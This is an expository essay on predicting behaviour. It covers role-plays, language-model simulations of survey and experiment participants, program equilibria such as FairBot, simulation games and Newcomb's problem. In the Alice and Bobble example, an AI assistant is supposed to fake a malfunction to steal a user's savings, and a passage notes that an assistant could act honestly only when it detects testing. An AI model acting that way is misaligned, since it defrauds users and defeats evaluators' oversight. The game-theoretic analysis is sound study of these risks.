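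Finding players who resemble the real parties may matter less. In some of the groups for the steel company's case, Green gave the chairman's part to students who considered themselves natural leaders and the financial parts to those who were good with numbers. Five of these eight groups were right, as were five of the nine with random casting. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but the results give no reason to put much effort into casting.

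Green estimated that writing a description of the situation takes an experienced person about 40 hours, and that running ten role-plays with six students in each costs the equivalent of another ten hours of that person's time. Asking ten game theorists costs about the same.

A role-play can also predict correctly but be of no use because people ignore the result. When New Zealand was about to split up its state electricity generator in 1999, the private company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of the competing generators. In these roles, the executives behaved so differently from how they thought the market would work that the company ignored the result. According to its general manager for electricity trading, the role-play "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

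## Having language models stand in for people

To run ten role-plays of the nurses' dispute, a forecaster has to find fifty people and keep them for about an hour. A language model can simulate fifty people's decisions in minutes. It can also play the part of someone who would never volunteer, such as the other company's chief executive.

The forecaster writes a prompt that describes a person and a situation, and asks the model what that person would do. For the ultimatum game, the prompt might be: "You are a 34-year-old nurse from Ohio. A stranger has ten dollars to divide and offers you two. Do you accept?" She repeats this with descriptions of other people. She can also repeat the same prompt, because the model's answers are partly random and may vary. The share of refusals is her forecast, and she tests it against what real responders do.

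A researcher can use the same simulated answers to predict an average, the effect of an experiment or one individual's choice, but some of these predictions can be much more accurate than others. Suppose 40 of 100 simulated responders refuse, as do 40 of the 100 real people they represent. The simulation predicts the average perfectly. But if it matches refusals to people no better than chance, it predicts only about 52 individual choices correctly (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60), fewer than the 60 it would get right by predicting that everyone accepts. And if raising the sum to 1,000 dollars cuts refusals to 30 among the real people and to 5 in the simulation, the simulation predicts the direction of the effect correctly but greatly overstates its size.

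### Averages and experiments

Even for averages, it is hard to improve much on the base rate. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested how well a language model predicts the way groups within a population answer survey questions. On questions held back from training, about 4.5 per cent of the predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real ones. The error was 5.6 per cent when the national figure was used for every group, and 5.1 per cent with a conventional statistical model. The held-back questions came from the same families of surveys as the training questions, which made the test easier.

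In an experiment, the forecaster tries to predict the difference between two conditions. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and more than 119,000 participants. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans in each condition, then subtracted the average answer in one condition from the average in the other. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85 in an earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues.

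The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the time the model's training data ended, which suggests that the model wasn't just recalling published results. But the predicted effects were systematically too large. The correlation doesn't show this, because multiplying every prediction by five would leave it unchanged. A forecaster can therefore use such predictions to choose which of ten messages to try first, but shouldn't rely on them to estimate how well that message will work.

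Ashokkumar and colleagues found that pooled human forecasts predicted these experiments about as well as the model did. The correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, but the model still roughly matched pooled experts. The model's main advantage is that it is cheaper than a panel of forecasters.

### Interviewing a thousand people

Predicting individuals requires information about them, and Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected a great deal of it from 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each person talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer that asked about their life story and views on society and followed up on their answers. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality test,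 five economic games for real money and five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Park and colleagues put each person's interview transcript into a prompt and told a language model to answer as that person. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers compared the model's accuracy with each person's own consistency. In the first version of the study, the model matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The researchers have since repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added simulations that used the survey answers, leaving out the question being predicted.

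| Prediction of survey answers | Accuracy | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Model given both | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

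Every method looks good in the last column because always giving the most common answer already scores 75 per cent. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that base rate and people's own consistency each method closes. Age, gender, race and similar facts close about 5 per cent of the gap, the interview 50 per cent, and the interview and survey together 67 per cent.

People's consistency isn't a strict upper limit on how accurately they can be predicted, either. Someone who answers "yes" nine times out of ten gives the same answer both times she is asked in 82 per cent of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), but a forecaster who always predicts "yes" is right 90 per cent of the time.

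Decision trees, a conventional method, did equally well on the survey, correctly predicting 72.6 per cent of answers from demographics and each person's other answers. But the trees had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question, whereas the language model can predict answers to a question that nobody has answered yet.

Some of the interview's value came from letting the model look up answers. After Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, the model can infer that someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. With a random fifth of the transcript, the model reached 67.1 per cent accuracy, so a much shorter interview might be enough.

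The extra information didn't help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on demographics missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, and those based on the interview and survey missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21, so there was room for improvement. The games matter most to anyone who wants to predict decisions, because they were the part of the study in which a choice cost the participants money. (Several of the researchers later founded a company, Simile, that sells simulations of this kind, or own shares in it.)

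### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one real person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for making them, with more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and susceptibility to various biases. In a first test, the twins matched people's answers 88 per cent as well as people matched their own answers when asked again, but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects.

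The same group ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited people from the dataset to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a participant would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They put the same questions to the twins and compared each twin's answers with those of its own human. If the human answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin's answer counted as 83 per cent accurate, because it missed by one step out of six.

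| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, answering at random | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None, using the language model | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Giving the model hundreds of answers about a person improved its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over telling it nothing, and the gain over giving it demographics alone could be due to chance. The correlation did improve, but only to 0.20, so the twins account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

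Peng and colleagues computed the correlation across people for each question. Park and colleagues had originally computed theirs across questions for each person, which makes a high correlation much easier to get. A forecaster who predicts the usual answer to each question for every person will get a good correlation across questions, because some answers are popular with nearly everyone. The same forecaster will get no correlation across people.

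The twins' averages were off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues point out that this is roughly as accurate as asking ten people. That is useful to a forecaster who can't ask anyone, but most market researchers can ask ten people themselves.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines whether twins allow researchers to survey fewer people. A researcher could survey some people, simulate many more, and use the twins' answers to correct for chance differences between the two groups. The best such correction reduces the number of people she needs to estimate an average by the square of the correlation between the twins' answers and people's real answers. A correlation of 0.20 reduces the number by 4 per cent, from 1,000 people to 960.

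Park and colleagues' survey results look much better than this, probably because their simulations predicted attitudes from other attitudes, while Peng and colleagues deliberately chose new tasks. The newer model may also have helped. In both studies, when the decisions were unlike anything in the prompt, more information about the person improved predictions little or not at all.

### Training a model on experiments

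Researchers can train a language model on records of what people did, instead of describing a person to an existing model. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They used this collection, Psych-101, to fine-tune (train further) Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The resulting model, Centaur, takes the instructions and everything a participant has seen and chosen so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

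Binz and colleagues scored Centaur by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to new participants' actual choices. Converted back into probabilities, the average scores were 64 per cent for Centaur, 57 per cent for specialised psychological models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they could be compared.

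Centaur also predicted choices well in experiments outside its training data, Psych-101. That data includes a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and Centaur predicted choices in a version about magic carpets better than a specialised model did (60 against 54 per cent). When a choice between two slot machines became a choice among three, Centaur typically assigned a probability of 66 per cent to the choices people made, compared with 38 per cent for the specialised model.

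The results were weaker for logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had left out of the training data entirely. Fine-tuning raised the typical probability from 15 to 19 per cent. The problems came from the American law school admission test, whose questions normally have five options, so random guessing would have done about as well if the experiment kept that format.

Predicting the next choice is also easier than producing a whole series of choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one slot machine usually pays and the other usually doesn't, until they swap halfway through. Suppose a player makes 100 choices and switches machines once. A rule that predicts "the same as last time" will be right 98 times out of 99, but a simulated player who follows that rule will never switch.

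When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play the game by itself, with its own choices fed back into the prompt, it adapted weakly to the swap. In some runs it stuck with the first machine to the end. Llama without the extra training behaved more like the benchmark, although it was worse at predicting the next choice. The benchmark was a simple learning model, so the result doesn't directly compare Centaur with people.

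They did have human data for a second game, in which people try the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur didn't show this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's exploration and total winnings on the same game were human-like, so a model can match people on some summary figures and still miss the effect the experimenters designed the game to measure.

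Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on information about the task. They took four tasks on which Centaur did especially well and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to choose the letter J every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the letters the participant had chosen so far, Centaur still outperformed those models on two.

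The instruction to choose J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems, because the prompt still included the participant's earlier choices. Anyone who sees a participant keep choosing I will doubt that she was told to choose J. Centaur's accuracy also fell in all three conditions, so it does use the descriptions. But the results with only the letters are hard to dismiss. People tend to repeat their last choice or alternate between options, and by learning such habits a model can apparently predict choices on some tasks better than a psychological theory can.

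Other critics point out that Centaur lacks human limitations, since it can recall far more digits and respond faster than people can (*Science*, 2025). *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether human-like choices are evidence of human-like mechanisms.

### Simulation or learned rules?

Under Goldman's conditions, a language model simulates a person only if it produces its answer through a process relevantly similar to the person's own. Language models learned from text that people wrote while reasoning, arguing and making decisions, and they may have acquired something like the processes that produced that text. But they also learned from psychology textbooks, opinion polls and gossip, which are full of general rules about people. A model that predicts that someone will refuse an offer in the ultimatum game could be using either a process like the person's own or a general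 rule.

Centaur predicted people's choices in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but an artificial agent's choices with only 35 per cent. Human participants had shown the same pattern. We would expect this from someone who uses her own mind as a model of others, but also from rules learned entirely from human data.

Stich and Nichols' test, which uses odd behaviour that the forecaster has no theory about, would be more useful. For a language model, the behaviour must also be absent from the training data, which rules out Milgram's experiment and the mug experiments. The unpublished studies that GPT-4 predicted come close to meeting this test, but human forecasters predicted the experiments about as well, so ordinary knowledge of people may have been enough. An unpublished effect would be evidence for simulation if people failed to predict it and a model reproduced it when shown only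 one condition at a time.

Researchers could also adapt Perner's test and see whether showing a model both conditions improves its predictions, which would point to a theory.

A third approach is to find out which information a model depends on. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) divides the input of models like Centaur into the instructions, what the participant sees, the results of earlier choices and the choices themselves. If a model were as accurate with only the earlier choices as with the full input, it would be continuing a sequence without using information about the task, so it couldn't be simulating a decision about the task.

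A model can be useful even if it doesn't reach its predictions the way people reach their choices. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed 50 experiments, ran them with Centaur in place of participants and used the results to develop theories, some of which also held up in ten experiments with people. The model's process matters in practice because forecasters often want to predict behaviour in situations unlike any in the training data. Learned patterns may not apply there, and a forecaster can't detect this from the model's accuracy on familiar tasks.

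### Giving the model a theory

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) looked for instructions that would make a model's predictions carry over to new situations. They started with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Someone who doesn't think about the opponent asks for 20. Someone who expects the opponent to ask for 20 asks for 19, and someone who expects 19 asks for 18.

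OpenAI's GPT-4o, without special instructions, asked for 19 in 87 per cent of its attempts. Only 12 per cent of the 108 students who had played the game in an earlier experiment did so, and most asked for 17 or 18. Manning and Horton therefore wrote ten instructions based on level-k reasoning, such as one telling the model that it thinks one to three steps ahead. They ran each many times and calculated which mixture best matched the students' choices. The best mixture gave 47 per cent of the weight to the instruction about one to three steps and 34 per cent to one about zero to five. Most of the rest went to an instruction to pick randomly among the lower numbers.

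The researchers would trust the mixture only if it passed a test on two variants of the game. They measured the mismatch between simulated and human choices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The theory-based mixture reduced the divergence from 0.93 to 0.15 in one variant and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the other.

Instructions that weren't based on a theory failed. A mixture of historical figures, 89 per cent of it Julius Caesar, barely improved on the plain model even in the original game. A mixture of instructions to "always pick 17", "always pick 18" and so on matched the original game perfectly, so a forecaster who looked only at that game would have chosen it, but it couldn't adapt when the payoffs changed.

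Manning and Horton then defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. They drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. They had fixed the mixture months earlier. After exclusions, they had 4,249 choices in 1,490 games.

The theory-based agents typically assigned people's actual choices 1.38 times the probability that Nash equilibrium did. The ratio was 1.48 for the cognitive hierarchy model and 1.54 for GPT-4o without instructions. The agents predicted better than equilibrium in 62 per cent of the games, but chance strongly affects that figure because each game had only about three players. Because the games were a random sample, the averages should hold for the whole family of games.

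The margin over random guessing was smaller than any of these, at 1.22. In a game with ten options, a ratio of 1.22 means giving the actual choice a probability of about 12 per cent instead of 10. Equilibrium did worse than guessing on this measure because it often puts nearly all its probability on one option, and the measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. The cognitive hierarchy model might have done better with a value of τ fitted to these games, but nobody had data to fit it to. The agents are meant for games like these, where such data don't exist. The theory describes how deeply people think, and the language model works out what thinking two steps ahead would mean under rules nobody has analysed.

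### Signs of a bad stand-in

Simulated people are often too alike. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographics, its answers varied 70 per cent as much as real ones. When they gave it the interview and survey, the figure was 87 per cent. Simulated attitudes also correlate too strongly with political ideology. The average correlation was 0.26 among real participants and 0.57 in the demographic simulation. If every simulated conservative holds every conservative opinion, the model is probably applying a stereotype.

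The simulated participants reacted much too strongly to experiments. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the demographic simulation overestimated the standardised effect by a median factor of 8.2, and the most detailed simulation by 4.9. A standardised effect is divided by the spread of responses, so too small a spread inflates it, but a spread 70 per cent as wide as the human one explains only a factor of 1.4. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who expects an effect five times too large will recruit only about one twenty-fifth of the people needed.

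Models also tend to choose more rationally than people do. In the economic games, Park and colleagues' simulations stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money, even with two hours of interview to draw on. When they fine-tuned another model on other participants' choices, it contributed more to the group than people did and predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. A forecaster who corrects a model for selfishness should check that the correction hasn't made it too generous.

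A model may get a published result, such as Milgram's obedience rate, right only because it has memorised it. To check, the forecaster can change the story, the numbers and the payoffs, as Manning and Horton did, and see whether the model's predictions change as people's choices do. An even safer check is to use an experiment whose results came out after the model's training data ended. If she can't do either, a pilot with even twenty people will often show whether the simulated answers are too uniform.

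### Language models in conflict role-plays

Green's role-plays probably worked because the parties reacted to one another, so simulated parties need to do the same. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with expert players in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the others, in ways that depended on the model.

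When the models wrote out a discussion among the players, the players interacted little. Whether the models wrote out a discussion or only stated the team's decision also affected how many actions they chose and how aggressive those actions were. The simulations also could not reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may well write more realistic discussions, but the results suggest that a simulated meeting can lack the interaction that makes a real one informative.

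*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives models and people the same list of options. In a crisis over Taiwan, the player for the United States can choose anything from sanctions on Chinese Communist Party members to a complete halt to semiconductor exports. The instructors rated the severity of each option beforehand, so the researchers can tell whether a model escalates more than a person even when they pick different actions.

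Both studies use human players as the standard, since a crisis that never happened has no real outcome. A model that matched the players' decisions could replace them, but the players might be wrong about what governments would do. Green's conflicts do have real outcomes, but a language model's training data may include accounts of them. A fair test would use conflicts that were still undecided when the model's training ended, and record the simulated decisions before the parties made theirs. Each party should also have its own run of the model with its own private instructions, because a single run writing both sides of a negotiation would have access to both sides' plans.

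## Predicting an agent that is predicting you

In a negotiation, the target may also be predicting the forecaster, and his choice may depend on what he expects her to do. If each simulates the other, her simulation has to include his simulation of her, which includes her simulation of him, and so on without end. Level-k players avoid this by assuming that their opponents think less deeply than they do, but two players facing each other can't both be right about that.

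People lose track of such a chain after a few steps. A computer could follow it forever, so researchers study the problem with programs that play games and can read each other's code. They mostly use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can take 1 dollar for herself or give the other player 3. If both give, each gets 3 dollars, and if both take, each gets 1. If only one takes, she gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Taking earns a player a dollar more whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both take and get 1 dollar instead of 3. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and taking "defecting".

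In the computer version, each player writes a program that chooses for her, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing. An obvious program to write is "run the opponent's program against this one, then do whatever it does". This rewards cooperation and works well against an opponent that always cooperates or always defects. But if both players submit it, each program runs the other endlessly and neither makes a choice. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe this infinite regress and one way to avoid it, which is to prove something about the other program without running it. The programs can also compare their code, or simulate each other with a small chance of stopping at each step.

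### Comparing the code

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Other researchers had found the same program in the 1980s. If both players submit it, each gets 3 dollars. If only one does, the other player gets at most 1 dollar, because the program defects against her. Neither player can gain by changing only her own program, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, called a program equilibrium. Neither program has to predict the other's choice, because identical programs with identical inputs make the same choice.

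Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could guarantee herself if the others tried to hurt her. In the prisoner's dilemma, that amount is 1 dollar. For example, both players could submit the same program, which makes the first player always cooperate and the second cooperate 60 per cent of the time, but defects if the other program is different. The first player gets 1.80 dollars on average and the second 3.40. This is unfair, but the first player would get at most 1 dollar if she submitted something else. Letting programs read each other therefore makes cooperation possible, but doesn't make any particular form of it likely.

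The method is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Two people who write their programs separately will almost never produce the same text.

Looser comparisons are easy to fool. In *49* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls a tournament in which some programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As he remembers it, the winner included such words in its code and defected anyway.

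### Proving what the other program will do

Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

It is harder to see what FairBot does against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. The copies cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if a formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can also prove P itself. A consistent system can therefore prove this statement only for claims that it can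 prove anyway, which is surprising because the statement only means that the system's proofs of P can be trusted.

Let P be the claim that FairBot cooperates with its copy. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the proof system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it can also prove P. Both copies find that proof and cooperate.

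The result depends on which proof the program looks for. Oesterheld told Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in this argument. A program that defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, would defect against its copy for the same reason.

Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell describe a variant that is easier to follow. Their program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will cooperate too. The proof is trivial against a copy of itself, because "I cooperate" and "my opponent cooperates" are then the same claim.

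FairBot predicts its opponent's choice by deriving it from general facts about arithmetic and the opponent's code, so it can cooperate with a version of itself written in another programming language. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 dollars when it could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues corrected this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy, but defects against a program that always cooperates and gets the 4 dollars.

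No real computer can search through infinitely many proofs, but Critch has shown that the programs still cooperate if they consider only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. A more serious difficulty, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, is that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the opponent's output if the opponent is a large neural network. A program can run a neural network without understanding it, so simulation is more practical if there is a way to make the simulation stop.

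### Simulating with a small chance of stopping

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) presents a simple way for a program to predict an opponent that is predicting it. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε set to 0.05. A has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs B, which also has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs A again. The chain can only end when one of these runs cooperates immediately, which eventually happens. The run that started it copies that choice, as does the run before that, until A cooperates. B cooperates for the same reason, so both players get 3 dollars.

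The chance that A starts at least n nested runs is 0.95ⁿ, so the expected number of nested runs is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-\varepsilon)^n = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} = \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 19$$

The chain reaches 100 nested runs only about six times in a thousand.

Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program defects 95 per cent of the time and gets 1 dollar. In the other 5 per cent it cooperates and gets nothing. It averages 0.95 dollars, only 5 cents less than if it defected every time. The defector gets 4 dollars when Oesterheld's program cooperates and 1 dollar when it defects, for an average of 1.15 dollars, which is less than the 3 dollars it would have got by cooperating.

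Any player who faces this program gives up 1 dollar by cooperating but raises her chance of receiving 3 dollars by 95 percentage points, which is worth 2.85 dollars on average. Cooperating pays as long as 3 × (1 − ε) is more than 1, so the program still works with ε just below two-thirds. A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower. If ε is 0.01, the program loses only 1 cent on average to a defector, but it needs an average of 99 nested runs against its copy.

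Filan thinks it is wasteful to run all these simulations when they only pass along the same answer. Oesterheld agrees and suggests analysing the two programs first. A compiler, which prepares code for running, could detect that every run either cooperates or copies another run, and skip directly to cooperation. The compiler would be proving a simple fact about the programs, so the fastest method combines simulation with theory.

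Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. His program does much the same within a single game, using nested simulations in place of earlier rounds.

The players don't have to use the same method to cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that his program and FairBot cooperate. FairBot needs a proof that Oesterheld's program will cooperate, and that program either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot's move. This is much like FairBot facing a copy of itself, so Löb's theorem applies again. PrudentBot also requires its opponent to defect against a constant defector, but Oesterheld's program occasionally cooperates with one. If ε is 0.05, the program defects against a constant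 defector 95 per cent of the time, and the two cooperate only if PrudentBot accepts that probability. If PrudentBot requires 99 per cent, it defects.

Cooper and colleagues explain that Oesterheld's program has more trouble with three players, because a program that runs more than one simulation at a time may never finish. Suppose each run stops with probability ε and otherwise simulates both opponents. If ε is 0.05, each run starts 1.9 others on average, so the number of runs tends to grow rapidly, and the process has only about a 5 per cent chance of ever ending. Giving all the programs the same random numbers helps, because every run at the same depth can then stop together. Cooper and colleagues found that, without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's text comparison can.

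### Paying to simulate the other player

Simulating another agent usually takes resources, and often only one side can do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. An honest assistant would make a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble would share equally. But Bobble may have told the assistant to fake a malfunction and take everything, in which case Bobble gets $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Alice expects this and declines, so neither side earns anything.

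Bobble then lets her see part of the assistant's code. For 7,000 dollars, she can hire a programmer to run it in isolation and find out what it will do. The game now has an equilibrium in which she pays for the simulation five times out of six and trusts the assistant without checking the rest of the time, while Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time.

With these numbers, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. An honest assistant earns Bobble 25,000 dollars. A dishonest one takes 150,000, but only the one time in six that Alice doesn't check, so it also earns 25,000 on average. The simulation costs Alice 7,000 dollars and saves her from losing 100,000 dollars 7 per cent of the time, so it is worth exactly what it costs. On average, she gains 16,250 dollars and Bobble gains 25,000. There is another equilibrium, in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice turns down the offer without checking.

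The price of a prediction changes the behaviour of the agent who might be predicted, but not the forecaster's. If the programmer charged only 1,000 dollars, Alice would still check five times out of six, because that rate makes cheating and honesty equally profitable for Bobble. Bobble would cheat less often, only 1 per cent of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that when the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other, letting the first simulate the second creates an equilibrium that is better for both, as long as simulation is easy enough. In other games, simulation can leave both players worse off. In their example, two people could start a successful business together, and one of them would protect the profits with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison, so she wouldn't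 try. If she could easily simulate her partner choosing a password, she could steal the money. Her partner would expect that and refuse to start the business.

When one player's gain is the other's loss, as in most board games, simulation can help only the simulator. But the ability to simulate can also hurt the simulator, even when it is free and optional. In another of the paper's games, the forecaster chooses a row and the target chooses a column. The forecaster's payoff is listed first.

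| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the target chooses left, which is better for him whatever the forecaster does. She chooses down and gets 2. If he expects her to simulate him and respond to what she sees, he does better by choosing right. She then has to choose up, so she gets 1 and he gets 2. She would have been better off if he had known that she couldn't predict him.

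All these results assume that a simulation reveals exactly what the target will do, even if he chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) drops that assumption. Suppose Alice's programmer can discover only how often the assistant cheats. Blind trust is worthwhile for Alice if that rate is below 20 per cent. Bobble can therefore set it at 19 per cent, which leaves her an average gain of 1,250 dollars, less than the programmer's fee. Knowing the rate doesn't protect her, because the theft depends on a random draw she can't see.

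The target can also cheat in simpler ways. Bobble could show Alice fake code or change the code after she has checked it. An assistant that can tell when it is being tested could choose to be honest only at those times.

### Simulations that both players watch

Alice's programmer runs the assistant in secret. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), two AI agents instead watch a simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma before they play it. The paper's definition of "agent" is loose and includes a language model with a given prompt and settings.

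A single simulation doesn't help. Agents who have just watched one know that they are real and that nothing they do can influence the other agent's choice, so they defect. Cooperation becomes possible if the simulated agents also watch a simulation before choosing, as do the agents in that simulation, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, each attempt to run another simulation has a small chance of failing, say 1 per cent. The agents in the deepest simulation choose without watching anything.

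Now no agent can tell whether it is real. With a 1 per cent chance of failure, there are on average 99 simulated versions of each agent for every real one. Only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs, and the simulated agents care only about the real game. Suppose every agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection. An agent that defects has a 1 per cent chance of being real, in which case it gains 1 dollar. If it is simulated, the agents watching it will defect, and so will all the agents above them, including the real pair. Its real counterpart then gets 1 dollar instead of 3. On average, defecting therefore gains 1 cent and loses 1.98 dollars.

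Kovařík and colleagues proved that this game is strategically equivalent to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed last round. Players can therefore sustain unfair arrangements as well as fair ones, which is a drawback of both games. For example, one agent could insist that the other let it defect whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10.

### Newcomb's problem

The uncertainty about being real also affects Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can see $1,000 in one box, and a second box is closed. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

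Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, which is taking both boxes. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way you get 1,000 dollars more by taking both. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about your payoff. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, that action is taking only the closed box, because people who do so get 990,000 dollars on average and people who take both get 11,000.

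The puzzle doesn't specify how the predictor works, but the method matters a great deal. Suppose it gave you a personality test last year, and predicts that people who scored high on trust will take one box. A persuasive new argument you hear on your way to the boxes may change your choice without changing your score. The test predicts by a general rule, so its accuracy depends on people continuing to behave as people with their scores usually do. A predictor that accurately simulates your reasoning, including your response to the new argument, will predict the changed choice.

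The difference can even change what evidential decision theory recommends. If you don't know your test score, taking one box is evidence that you scored high. Once you know your score, your choice gives you no further evidence about the closed box, so the theory recommends taking both. With the simulation, there is no score to look up, so you could learn what the simulated copy chose only by checking directly or by making the choice yourself.

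Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in either case, unless you might be the simulated copy. If the simulation is good enough, the copy has the same thoughts as you and can't tell that it isn't real. Suppose the copy wants the real person to get the money, and you think there is a 50 per cent chance that you are the copy. If you are the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the closed box. If you are real, taking both boxes gets you an extra 1,000 dollars. The expected gain is then 500,000 dollars from taking one box and 500 dollars from taking both, so a causal decision theorist should take one box as well. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the copy is enough to make taking one box the better choice.

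This argument gives no reason to take one box from a predictor that relies on a personality test, because the test doesn't simulate anyone who could be wondering which boxes to take. It also fails if the simulated copy of you cares only about its own money, or if you can see something that the simulation must have left out. A predictor could reach the right answer with a crude model of you that has no point of view.

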